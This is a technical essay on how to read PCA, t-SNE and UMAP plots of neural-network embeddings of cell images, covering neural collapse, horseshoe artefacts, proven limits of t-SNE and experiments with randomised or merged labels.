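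The usual mathematical explanation of neural collapse ignores the images. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) explains that theorists treat the penultimate features as numbers that training can set freely, then look for the arrangement that minimises the loss. For classes of equal size, this is a regular simplex, in which all class means are the same distance apart. A fully collapsed layout therefore reflects the number of classes and not how similar they are. Lymphocytes would be exactly as far from monocytes as from any other cell type, however similar the two look under a microscope. Papyan and colleagues also observe that a collapsed network is no more likely to confuse one pair of classes than another.

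The supervised plot by Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues shows the stages of DNA replication in order. Five fully collapsed stages would be equidistant and have no order, so the visible gradient means that collapse was incomplete for those nuclei. If the theory applies, the gradient among the training images would fade with enough further training. Similarities between classes are easier to find before the features have fully collapsed.

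### How much variance two components can keep

Collapse also determines how much of the variance a PCA plot can show. Suppose there are $K$ classes of equal size and the within-class spread has vanished, so that $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B$. Let $m_1, \dots, m_K$ be the centred class means, each of length $r$, and let $M$ be the matrix with these means as its columns. Then

$$\Sigma_T = \frac{1}{K} M M^\top.$$

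The matrix $MM^\top$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the smaller matrix $M^\top M$, whose entries are the products $m_j \cdot m_k$. These are $r^2$ on the diagonal and $-r^2/(K-1)$ everywhere else, so

$$M^\top M = \frac{r^2}{K-1}\left(K I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying this matrix by $\mathbf{1}$ gives zero. Multiplying it by any vector whose entries sum to zero just rescales that vector by $r^2K/(K-1)$. There are $K-1$ independent vectors of the second kind, so after dividing by $K$, the covariance matrix has $K-1$ equal eigenvalues of $r^2/(K-1)$ and no others. The first two components together explain

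$$\frac{2}{K-1}$$

of the variance. That is all of it for three classes, 50% for five, 14% for 15 and 10% for 21, the number of cell types in the marrow study by Sulley and Tranesh.

The number of classes therefore affects how tidy a PCA plot looks, regardless of how good the network is. A collapsed network with three classes always gives three tight clusters at the corners of a triangle. For an equally good network with 21 classes, the plotted plane holds only a tenth of the variance, and some clusters are likely to land close together. The difference between the two plots is not evidence that the first network learned its categories better.

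A low percentage on the axes is also ambiguous. It could mean that the embeddings vary in hundreds of unrelated ways, or that the network has separated many classes almost perfectly. The full list of eigenvalues would usually distinguish these cases, because a collapsed network has $K-1$ large values of similar size followed by a steep drop.

### Two valid plots of the same four classes

When eigenvalues are equal, PCA has no basis for choosing among the corresponding directions. Any pair of perpendicular axes within the $K-1$ dimensions explains the same share of the variance, and small accidents of sampling or rounding determine which pair the software prints. This can change what a reader sees. Suppose four classes have collapsed to the means in the second column:

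| Class | Mean | Plot on the first two axes | Plot at right angles to (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphocyte | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Monocyte | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Neutrophil | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1.41) |
| Eosinophil | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1.41) |

Any two of these means differ by 2 in exactly two coordinates, so every pair is $\sqrt{8} = 2.83$ apart. The covariance matrix is the identity, so its three eigenvalues are all 1 and any two components explain 67% of the variance.

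The first plot has one class at each corner of a square. In the second, an equally correct PCA plot, lymphocytes and monocytes share a single spot because they differ only along the third component, which the plot does not show. They lie at +1.41 and −1.41 on that component. If the rows of $W$ equal the class means, a lymphocyte gets a score of 3 for its own class and −1 for each of the others. Softmax converts these scores to a probability of 95% for lymphocyte and 1.7% for each alternative, so monocyte is no more likely than eosinophil. A reader could still mistake the overlap for evidence that the network confuses lymphocytes with monocytes, since these cells can look alike.

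Classes can therefore overlap in a PCA plot even when the model does not confuse them. In real data the eigenvalues are never exactly equal, so the software always returns a definite set of components, but if the eigenvalues are close, a different random sample of cells may give a noticeably different plot. Redrawing the plot from several samples is an easy way to check for this. Plotting more pairs of components can also reveal separation that the first plot hides, and showing all the differences between $K$ collapsed classes takes $K-1$ components.

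### Common and rare classes

Cell datasets seldom have classes of equal size. The $2/(K-1)$ result requires balance both in the training images, which shape the class means, and in the plotted images, which determine how heavily each mean counts. In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) derived the arrangement that replaces the regular simplex when some classes are larger than others. Each class still shrinks to a point, but the lengths and angles of the means depend on the class sizes. They also trained networks on unbalanced versions of three standard datasets. The features approached the new arrangement much faster than they did the regular simplex, though less closely as the imbalance increased. In *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, Hong and Ling (2023) also proved that the angles vary with class size.

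The formulas from Thrampoulidis and colleagues imply that PCA can hide differences between classes that a network separates perfectly. Take ten classes, five of which have ten times as many training images as the other five. In a PCA of all the training images, the first four components distinguish only the common classes from one another. The rare classes all have coordinates of zero on these components, so they share one spot in the middle of the plot. If the PCA instead uses equal numbers of images from each class, the first four components distinguish only the rare classes, and the common ones share a spot. In both cases, the first two components explain about 35% of the variance. These idealised calculations suggest that a paper should state how many cells of each type went into the PCA, and that readers shouldn't treat rare cell types bunching together near the centre as strong evidence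 that the network confuses them.

Sometimes rare classes that bunch together in the plot also do so in the network's features. Hong and Ling find a threshold of class imbalance beyond which the features of the rare classes merge into a single vector, so the network can't tell those classes apart. Thrampoulidis and colleagues find that this merging does not occur when the penalty on large weights is small and the imbalance is finite. The plot could look the same whether or not the features have merged, but the accuracy for each rare class would be very different.

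The training loss matters too. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, prove that averaging the loss within each class and then across classes restores the regular simplex, whatever the class sizes. This averaging weights each image by the inverse of its class size. A PCA of the full dataset will still have unequal eigenvalues, because the common classes contribute more points to the covariance matrix.

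### When stain and size dominate the plot

A frozen encoder, one that researchers use without further training, raises a different problem. If it never trained on cell types, nothing has enlarged the differences between them or reduced the rest of the variation. Suppose its embeddings vary along three independent axes:

- The first follows the intensity of the stain and has variance 25.
- The second follows the size of the cell and has variance 9.
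- The third separates two equally common cell types, with means at −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 within each type.

The variance along the class axis is 4 between the types plus 0.3² = 0.09 within them, or 4.09. The total is 38.09. PCA selects stain and size, which explain 34/38.09, or 89%, of the variance. Neither is related to cell type in this example, so the plot shows one cloud with the two colours mixed.

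The types barely overlap along the third axis. A cut-off at zero is 6.7 standard deviations from each type's mean, so if the spread within each type follows a normal distribution, fewer than one cell in ten billion falls on the wrong side. A linear probe would find this boundary easily. The plot does capture 89% of the variance, but a reader who concluded from this that it shows nearly everything of interest would be badly misled.

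The result also depends on a small difference in scale. With means at −2.9 and +2.9, the class axis has a variance of 8.5, ranks third behind size, and is missing from a plot of the first two components. With means at −3 and +3, it has a variance of 9.09 and becomes the second component, so the plot shows two clean clusters. The types are almost perfectly separable in both cases. Standardising would not reliably fix this. If each axis were a single feature, all three would then have variance 1, and PCA would not favour the class axis over the other two. Real embeddings also spread stain, size and cell type over many features at once, so rescaling single features does not necessarily shrink the stain signal.

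*Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* describes the same problem in a simulated mixture of two groups, where the first principal component points in a direction that holds no information about the groups. The 2021 study also tried four methods that search for directions in which the points have unusual skewness or kurtosis, rather than large variance. All four came close to the direction that best separates the groups, without using labels. Such a method could also work on the stain example, because the class axis has two narrow peaks and a kurtosis of about 1.1, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

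The lymphoma images in *Autoencoder-Assisted Stacked Ensemble Learning for Lymphoma Subtype Classification* are probably a real example of this, since separating the subtypes required components beyond the first two. Audits across hospitals have measured how large the stain or scanner signal is in actual cell encoders. The arithmetic shows only that a cell-type difference can be very easy to detect and still be too small, relative to such signals, to appear in the plot.

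### Why a gradient bends into an arch

When cells pass gradually from one state to another instead of forming separate groups, their sequence often appears in a PCA plot as an arch, or as a horseshoe if the ends curl inwards. This happens even when only one property of the cells is changing.

A small example shows how. Suppose five stages have six features, and each stage has two features switched on, one of which it shares with the next stage:

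| Stage | Features | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.87 | 0.71 |
| Early-mid | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.87 | −0.20 |
| Mid | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1.02 |
| Mid-late | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.87 | −0.20 |
| Late | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Neighbouring stages are 1.41 apart. Early and late are four steps apart, so on a straight path the distance between them would be 5.66. It is only 2, the same as between early and mid, because the distance stops growing once two stages share no features. The path therefore has to bend. The first component contrasts the first half of the sequence with the second. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first, and the largest remaining contrast is between the ends and the middle. Together, the two components explain 80% of the variance, and plotting them gives a U shape.

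Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out a general version. They studied multidimensional scaling, which places points on a page so as to match a table of distances, and which gives the same picture as PCA if the distances are ordinary straight-line ones. Their model has points spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with a dissimilarity of $1 - e^{-|x-y|}$, which grows more slowly as points get further apart. For a point at position $x$, the first two coordinates are approximately proportional to

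$$\sin\big(3.67(x - \tfrac12)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(6.39(x - \tfrac12)\big).$$

The sine is negative at one end and positive at the other. The cosine is close to −1 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Plotted against each other, they trace a horseshoe, even though only position along the line varies. Diaconis and colleagues add that a follow-up by de Leeuw explains this more generally: for dissimilarities like these, the first coordinate can always be taken to increase along the sequence and the second to have a single peak.

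Their real data were the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. The plot had two horseshoes, one for each party. The method produced the curves, but the order of members along them broadly matched independent ratings of how liberal they were.

Biologists have disagreed about whether to treat the arch as an artefact. Morton, Toran and colleagues (2017), in *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses*, trace the artefact view in ecology to the early 1980s and argue against it. In their soil samples, microbes that thrive in acid soil tend to be absent from alkaline soil, so the arch reflects a real gradient in pH. Shah, Meng and colleagues (2024), who studied horseshoe shapes in PCA plots of single cells, argue that the arch also reflects real gradients in gene activity in embryos and in developing blood cells of the liver. Morton and colleagues had proposed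 that the arch appears because distances level off completely. Shah and colleagues still got an arch from simulated data in which the distances never stopped growing, so complete levelling-off isn't necessary.

An arch in the plot is decent evidence that the cells form some kind of continuous sequence, but the bend itself is not evidence of anything more.

### Reading progression from an arch

People often mistake the second component for a second biological process, such as one that switches on in mid-sequence and off again at the end. In the five-stage example, no such process exists. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn generally about this kind of inference in neuroscience, because a method such as PCA optimises a particular statistical property, which need not agree with the most intuitive explanation of the data. Awareness of the arch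 seems patchy. *Consequences of PCA graphs, SNP codings, and PCA variants* mentions an extensive search of the genomics literature that found only two papers discussing it.

Distances across the arch can mislead as well. In the plot of the five stages, late cells are 1.73 from early cells and 1.93 from mid cells, though both distances are 2 in the full space, so a reader might wrongly think that late cells are returning to their early state. The first component alone doesn't give the order, since early and early-mid cells have the same value on it. In the model that Diaconis and colleagues analysed, the first coordinate peaks about 93% of the way along the line and then falls slightly, so the most advanced cells would not be furthest to the right. The order has to be read along the curve. Even then, the plot doesn't show which end comes first, because the sign of each component is arbitrary.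 Spacing along the curve reflects how fast appearance changes, not how much time passes.

The shape gives some information about the kind of change. If all the features rise in proportion to a single quantity such as brightness, the cells form a straight line and the first component explains nearly all the variance, as it did for the human cells of Ng-Kee-Kwong and colleagues. An arch suggests instead that intermediate cells have features that neither end shares. Shah and colleagues found no arch when they simulated cell types as separate blocks without overlap between neighbours, and the classes in a fully collapsed classifier are similarly separate. An arch in a classifier's plot therefore suggests that neighbouring classes still overlap in their features, though five equidistant classes in an arbitrary plane will surround the centre in the correct order by chance one time in 12.

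None of this shows what the gradient represents, because stain that fades over weeks or focus that drifts across a slide could produce an arch as smooth as the one from cell development. To claim progression, a researcher needs an independent measure of progress, such as elapsed time or DNA content, and has to show that it changes with position along the curve.

The arch may also help explain why all three altered cell lines in the *Rif1* experiment shifted along the second component of the self-supervised embeddings. If S phase forms an arch in those embeddings, a change in the share of cells at mid-S phase would move the average along that component even if no individual nucleus looked abnormal for its stage. The line that kept one normal copy of the gene showed no increase in early nuclei, which is some evidence against this explanation, but early nuclei occupy only one end of the arch.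 Comparing nuclei at the same stage across the cell lines would be a better test.

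## What has been proved about t-SNE and UMAP plots

When classes overlap in a PCA plot, researchers often try t-SNE or UMAP. The classes often separate in the new plot, as they did in the lymphoma study. *Network Approaches for Charting the Transcriptomic and Epigenetic Landscape*, a review of gene-activity research, gives the usual reason for switching: a PCA plot is of little use when the variance is spread over many components.

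In the extreme case of ten fully collapsed classes, the class means are all the same distance apart. At most three points can be equally far from one another on a flat page, so any plot of all ten must distort some of the distances. In a PCA plot, some of the clusters overlap. t-SNE and UMAP tend to keep clusters apart but distort the distances between them. In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) drew 5,000 points from ten equally separated clusters in ten dimensions. The clusters overlapped heavily under PCA. t-SNE separated them but placed some in a ring around others, though no cluster was more central than another in the data.

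The t-SNE plot is more useful in this example, but a cleaner plot isn't necessarily stronger evidence. A method that tends to produce separate groups may do so even when the groups in the data are weak.

### How the two methods place points

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It starts in the full feature space, where $x_i$ is the embedding of cell $i$, and calculates how strongly each other cell $j$ counts as a neighbour of $i$:

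$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

These affinities sum to 1 for each cell and fall quickly with distance, at a rate that depends on $\sigma_i$. The user sets $\sigma_i$ indirectly by choosing a "perplexity", which is roughly the effective number of neighbours per cell. The software picks each $\sigma_i$ so that the entropy of the cell's affinities equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, which makes $\sigma_i$ small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. It then combines the affinities in the two directions into $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, where $n$ is the number of cells.

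For positions $y_i$ on the page, t-SNE uses a different formula. It gives each pair of points a closeness $c_{ij} = 1/(1+d_{ij}^2)$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between $y_i$ and $y_j$, and divides this by the total over all pairs:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l} c_{kl}}.$$

The software moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, which it measures by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

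$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

A pair with $p_{ij}$ close to zero adds almost nothing to this sum, whatever its $q_{ij}$. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* that t-SNE is designed this way to prioritise near neighbours, even if large distances are distorted.

The formula for $q$ also stretches gaps, because it falls off more slowly than the formula for $p$. Suppose every cell is 1 unit from cells of its own type and 3 units from cells of the other type, and $\sigma_i = 1$. A cell's affinity for its own type is then $e^{-0.5}/e^{-4.5}$, or about 55, times its affinity for the other type. To get the same ratio in the plot, cells that are 0.8 units from their own type have to be 9.4 units from the other, so a threefold difference in distance becomes nearly twelvefold. Two dimensions rarely allow an exact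 match for every pair, but the method pushes the points toward one.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), from 2018, works similarly, but the user chooses a number of neighbours instead of a perplexity. UMAP links each cell to that many nearest neighbours, gives each link a strength between 0 and 1 that allows for local density, and then arranges the points to minimise a cross-entropy between these links and the layout. Coda and colleagues cite evidence that strengthening t-SNE's attractive forces makes its pictures resemble UMAP's. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) argues that researchers, who usually set the graph of links aside, should analyse it directly because it is more faithful to the data than the layout. The main theorems concern t-SNE, and the evidence that they extend to UMAP is mostly experimental.

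### When real clusters will appear

The positive results rely on a step called early exaggeration. For about the first 250 iterations, standard software multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant such as 12, which pulls neighbours together more strongly. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that a well-defined cluster shrinks exponentially fast towards a small ball during this phase. Two of these balls could still land on the same spot, but this is extremely unlikely from a random start.

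Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled out such mergers, with high probability, by tracking the centres of the clusters as well. They call a cluster fully visible if any two of its points are at most half as far from each other as from any point outside it. Every cluster becomes visible under three conditions:

- Most distances within a cluster are close to a single value.
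- Squared distances between clusters exceed those within them by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of points.
- No cluster is smaller than a tenth of the average size.

The required separation can be much smaller than a cluster's radius. For round Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, the centres have to be about $d^{1/4}$ apart, while each cluster has a radius of about $d^{1/2}$. With the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, these distances are roughly 7 and 45, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. PCA can therefore hide real groups that t-SNE reveals. In an illustration by Arora and colleagues, ten clusters whose centres are half a radius apart merge under PCA and separate under t-SNE.

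Real cell data may not meet these conditions. The 21 types in the marrow collection average about 8,160 images, so a plot of the whole collection would need at least 816 images of each type, and rare types can easily fall short. Yang, Chen and Corander found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets did not meet the separation conditions. A missing cluster is therefore weak evidence that the features don't separate a class.

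Both theorems also assume that the data are clustered, whereas someone looking at a published figure has only the plot and must infer from it whether they are.

### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

The silhouette score measures how strongly a set of points is clustered. For cell $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other cells of its class, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the cells of the nearest other class. Then

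$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}.$$

The score for a dataset is the average over all cells. In the example with distances of 1 and 3, the score is $(3-1)/3 = 0.67$.

Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances of 1 and 3 to 10.05 and 10.44, and lowers the silhouette score to 0.04. The affinities do not change, because in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ the extra 100 multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, $\exp(-100/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. So t-SNE can still produce the same plots, with the same wide gap, even though the distances now differ by 4% instead of threefold.

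Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved a general version of this observation in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. For almost any clustered dataset, there is another that has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity, but whose silhouette score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data whose score is barely above zero.

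They also built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers derived from gene activity. They computed the squared distances between cells, shrank them to a small range, added 1 to each and used multidimensional scaling to find points with those squared distances. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets were hard to tell apart. The UMAP plots also showed much the same clusters, though in different positions.

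The impostor dataset keeps the order of all the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would do equally well on both datasets. The impostor's plot therefore doesn't really mislead a researcher who only wants to know whether the features separate the cell types. But the plot can't show how large the difference between types is compared with the other variation among cells.

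Something similar happens without an adversary when many features vary independently from cell to cell, because they add roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions and found that, as the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more alike while the t-SNE plot hardly changed. They acknowledge that this may be useful because it filters out noise. Reducing the data with PCA first, as many researchers do, removes the exact invariance, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots. The width of the gaps in t-SNE plots is therefore a poor way to compare two encoders, or the same encoder before and after training.

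A plot may also show a gap where the data are continuous. Calder and colleagues studied the simplest case, one-dimensional data drawn on a line, in the limit of very many points. They proved that there is one smooth best arrangement, along with infinitely many broken ones that are equally good under a relaxed definition of the objective. This is consistent with the observation that t-SNE can split data in seemingly arbitrary places. When Linderman and Steinerberger ran the standard t-SNE software on points along a straight line, it produced a tangled line. A gap between two stages of cell maturation is therefore not good evidence of a sudden change.

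### One added point, and hidden outliers

Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. When they added a single point at the overall mean, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot. PCA still showed both, with the new point between them.

This happens because of how distances behave in high dimensions. If each feature has variance 1, two points from the same cluster are typically about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the cluster's centre. Unless the clusters are far apart, a point added at the overall mean is not much further away than the centre, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others and takes up much of their affinity. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably. The experiment was designed to distort the plots, and real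 cells rarely sit at the mean of a dataset. A patient's average embedding might, so plotting patient averages together with single cells could be risky.

t-SNE can also make extreme outliers look close to the other points. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the width of the empty band between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). In any t-SNE plot of a large dataset, this ratio is at most about 3.3, however remote the outlier was in the data, and in practice it rarely exceeded 0.2. This is because t-SNE makes each cell's affinities sum to 1, so even a cell that resembles no others is pulled towards some of them. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the rest.

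The group of dead cells that Eulenberg and colleagues found with t-SNE is consistent with this, because cells in a group can be one another's neighbours. A single abnormal cell on a slide might not stand out.

### The limits of a flat page

A better algorithm could not remove all of these distortions. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, required only that neighbours end up closer together than non-neighbours, whatever the exact distances. They proved that for the overwhelming majority of possible neighbour networks, the number of dimensions needed grows with the number of points, so no fixed number is enough. Clear clusters don't generally remove the problem. This doesn't contradict the positive theorems, because a plot can show which cluster a cell belongs to and still get its neighbours within the cluster wrong.

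The theorem doesn't show how badly a typical cell plot distorts neighbourhoods, so researchers have to measure the distortion. In ordinary Euclidean space, most networks of 10,000 points need over 660 dimensions, but a typical network in that calculation links every point to about half of the others. Cell plots use a few dozen neighbours per point at most. For sparse networks, the proven minimum number of dimensions grows very slowly. With 10,000 points and 16 neighbours each, it is only about 1.6.

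### The dispute over single-cell plots

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, used gene-activity data, mostly from mouse cells, to compare each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the full data. The average Jaccard distance, which is the share of cells on either list that are not on both, was consistently above 0.7. A distance above 0.7 means that fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. Chari and Pachter also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings in the plot had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full data.

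Their results on mixing matter for any plot coloured by batch. Two methods of merging two sets of pancreas cells mixed them about equally well in the full data, but in UMAP one result looked well mixed and the other looked separate. The overlap between the two blood smear datasets in the UMAP by Jang and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence of mixing than it appears. Changing the number of neighbours from 5 to 50 also made some cell populations seem to exist in only one of the two experimental conditions.

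In their best-known test, Chari and Pachter trained a network called Picasso to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. They scored how well the elephant, t-SNE and UMAP plots preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them. The elephant did about as well as the other two, or better. They concluded that t-SNE and UMAP plots are counter-productive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but objected that both depend on distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. On the same three datasets, they measured how well a cell's 10 nearest neighbours in the plot predict its type. Accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP also kept between 15% and 40% of the original neighbours, while PCA and the elephant kept under 5%.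 The two sides therefore agree that most of a cell's exact neighbours change in t-SNE and UMAP plots, although the new ones are usually of the same type.

This comparison could have been circular, because the cell types came from clustering the data. So Lause and colleagues simulated a dataset with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. This is good evidence that t-SNE and UMAP plots are less arbitrary than the elephant-shaped plot.

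Lause and colleagues also found that silhouette scores were much higher in the plots than in the full data. They suggest that distances in the full data are unreliable because there are so many dimensions, so a plot may be better if it doesn't preserve them. But the theorem by Bergam and colleagues shows that t-SNE can raise the score however weak the clusters are. Both effects probably contribute, and we can't tell from a plot's score how much each one does.

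The two sides disagree less in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Neither recommends calculating anything from the two coordinates. Lause and colleagues endorse using the plots to form hypotheses, as long as researchers then test them in the full data. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and one of UMAP's inventors, take the same view in their review and give examples of plots that revealed duplicated samples and wrong labels. This advice seems right for cell images too, but all these measurements come from gene activity, so the exact percentages may not apply to images.

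### Which features a reader can use

The area of a cluster is easy to misread. If the cells of one class vary ten times as much as those of another, t-SNE sets $\sigma_i$ about ten times larger for the more varied class. This cancels the difference, so both classes can cover similar areas, and a compact cluster can contain cells that are not alike.

| Feature | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
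| Neighbourhoods | Cells close together on the page usually come from the same region of the full space, but most exact neighbours may differ |
| Gaps | A gap suggests groups worth testing; its width is uninformative, and it may cut through a continuum |
| Distances between clusters | Very little, including which clusters are closest |
| Sizes of clusters | Very little about how varied the cells are |
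| Outliers | A separate group is worth inspecting, but the absence of outliers means little |

If a plot mixes the colours of different classes, either the data or the layout could be responsible. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) distinguish the two by checking the neighbour graph before the software draws the plot. For each point, they calculate the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label. If that share is high and the plot still mixes the classes, the layout is causing the mixing. If it is low, no layout of that graph can be expected to separate the classes, and the researcher can try a different perplexity or accept that the labels don't match the groups in the data.

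## Experiments that change the labels or the features on purpose

Lymphocytes and monocytes have different labels and look different, and a trained network computes different features for them. When the clusters in a plot match the cell types, they might come from the labels, the cells' appearance, or both, and an ordinary study can't tell which. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one factor and leaving the others alone. For example, they can assign labels at random, or give two dissimilar classes the same label and check whether the network's features still distinguish them.

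The main experiments of this kind use everyday photographs or synthetic data, not cells. Many use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training, in ten classes such as airplane, dog and truck. The networks are often the same ones that cell researchers use, so findings about what training can do to the features probably carry over. Findings about how much detail the features keep depend more on the images, and CIFAR-10 is an easy case because a lymphocyte looks much more like a monocyte than a dog looks like an airplane.

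### Clusters that follow meaningless labels

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. They trained ResNet-18 and a plain four-layer network, each at several widths. Wider networks made fewer training errors, and their features collapsed more. Networks that were wide enough memorised every label, and their features shrank towards one point per label, as they do with correct labels.

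A plot of those training features, coloured by label, would look like a plot from an excellent classifier, even though each cluster would contain a random mixture of airplanes, dogs and trucks. The network could only guess the random label of a new image, with 10% accuracy. Tight clusters of training images therefore show that a network has fitted its labels, whether or not the labels are meaningful.

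This probably applies even more to cells, because cell datasets are often smaller and so easier to memorise. However, Zhu and colleagues trained without altering the images. Random flips and crops make memorising harder, and many teams stop training once accuracy on validation images levels off. Most published cell classifiers have clearly learned more than a list of labels, but the evidence for this is their test accuracy, not a plot of their training images.

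In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues fixed the weights of the final layer before training, assigning each class a corner of a regular simplex, and trained only the rest of the network. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with a fixed final layer matched the test accuracy of one that learned its final layer, at around 95%. The assignment of classes to corners did not depend on the photographs, so the position of a cluster in such a network is as arbitrary as the order of the classes in a list.

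Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, randomly split each of ten real classes into two, so that half of the frogs had one label and half had another. After training, the features of the training images formed 20 clusters. A reader who didn't know about the random split might think the two frog clusters were two kinds of frog.

The real classes still had some influence. Early in training, the features were converging towards ten clusters, one for each real class. They separated into 20 only after the network had reached 100% training accuracy, and even then the two halves of a class stayed somewhat closer to each other than to other classes. The stage of training at which researchers draw a plot therefore seems to matter, because clusters that appear before the network has fitted every label are more likely to come from the images.

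Labels in cell data are seldom random, but the boundary between two maturation stages can be partly arbitrary, and experts may draw it in different places. A network trained for long enough may separate the embeddings wherever the labels change. A gap between "early" and "early-mid" nuclei in a plot of training images is therefore weak evidence of a natural boundary. Plotting new cells helps if the experts labelled inconsistently, because the network cannot have memorised the new cells' labels. It helps less if they applied an arbitrary rule consistently, because the network can learn the rule and apply it to new cells.

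### Structure that the labels leave out

In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes into five unnatural pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its features had collapsed by the usual measures. A PCA plot of all the training images shows five clusters, one for each merged label. But when they applied t-SNE to one merged class at a time, each class divided into two groups that matched the original classes. This division remained after 1,000 passes through the training images.

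To measure how much of the original information remained, they ran a clustering algorithm on the t-SNE plot of each merged class and trained a linear probe on the full features, using the resulting ten groups as labels. The probe reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the features had fully collapsed, the probe would have had to guess between two classes every time, and its accuracy could not have been much above 50%.

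The researchers made the task easier by setting the algorithm to look for exactly two groups in each merged class. This matters for cells, because a biologist looking for unknown subtypes doesn't know how many there are. The researchers also matched the groups to class names in whichever way gave the highest score, which hardly matters with thousands of test images.

It may seem contradictory that the features had collapsed and still contained ten groups. One reason lies in the usual score for collapse, which is

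$$\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

Here $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the between-class covariance. It is zero in any direction along which the class means don't differ, so the score ignores within-class variation in those directions. Even a measure that counts every direction can be close to zero when small subclusters remain, because it compares within-class variation with the much larger distances between classes.

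Subclusters can be too small to see in a PCA plot and still be easy to separate, as an invented example shows. Suppose the means of five merged classes form a regular simplex at distance 10 from the centre. Each class consists of two equally common subclasses, 0.5 to either side of the class mean, along a direction perpendicular to the differences between class means and to the other classes' subclass directions. Images scatter around their subclass mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. The variance between merged classes is 100, which is 400 times the variance of 0.25 between subclasses. PCA on all the images uses its first four components for the merged classes, so the usual plot shows five dots. Yet a cut-off halfway between two subclasses is five standard deviations from each, so if the scatter is normal, fewer than one image in a million falls on the wrong side.

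If a researcher instead fits PCA to only one merged class, the subclass direction has a variance of 0.26, compared with 0.01 for the other directions, and becomes the first component. Researchers can therefore look for hidden subtypes in a classifier's features by refitting PCA within each class, which takes little computation.

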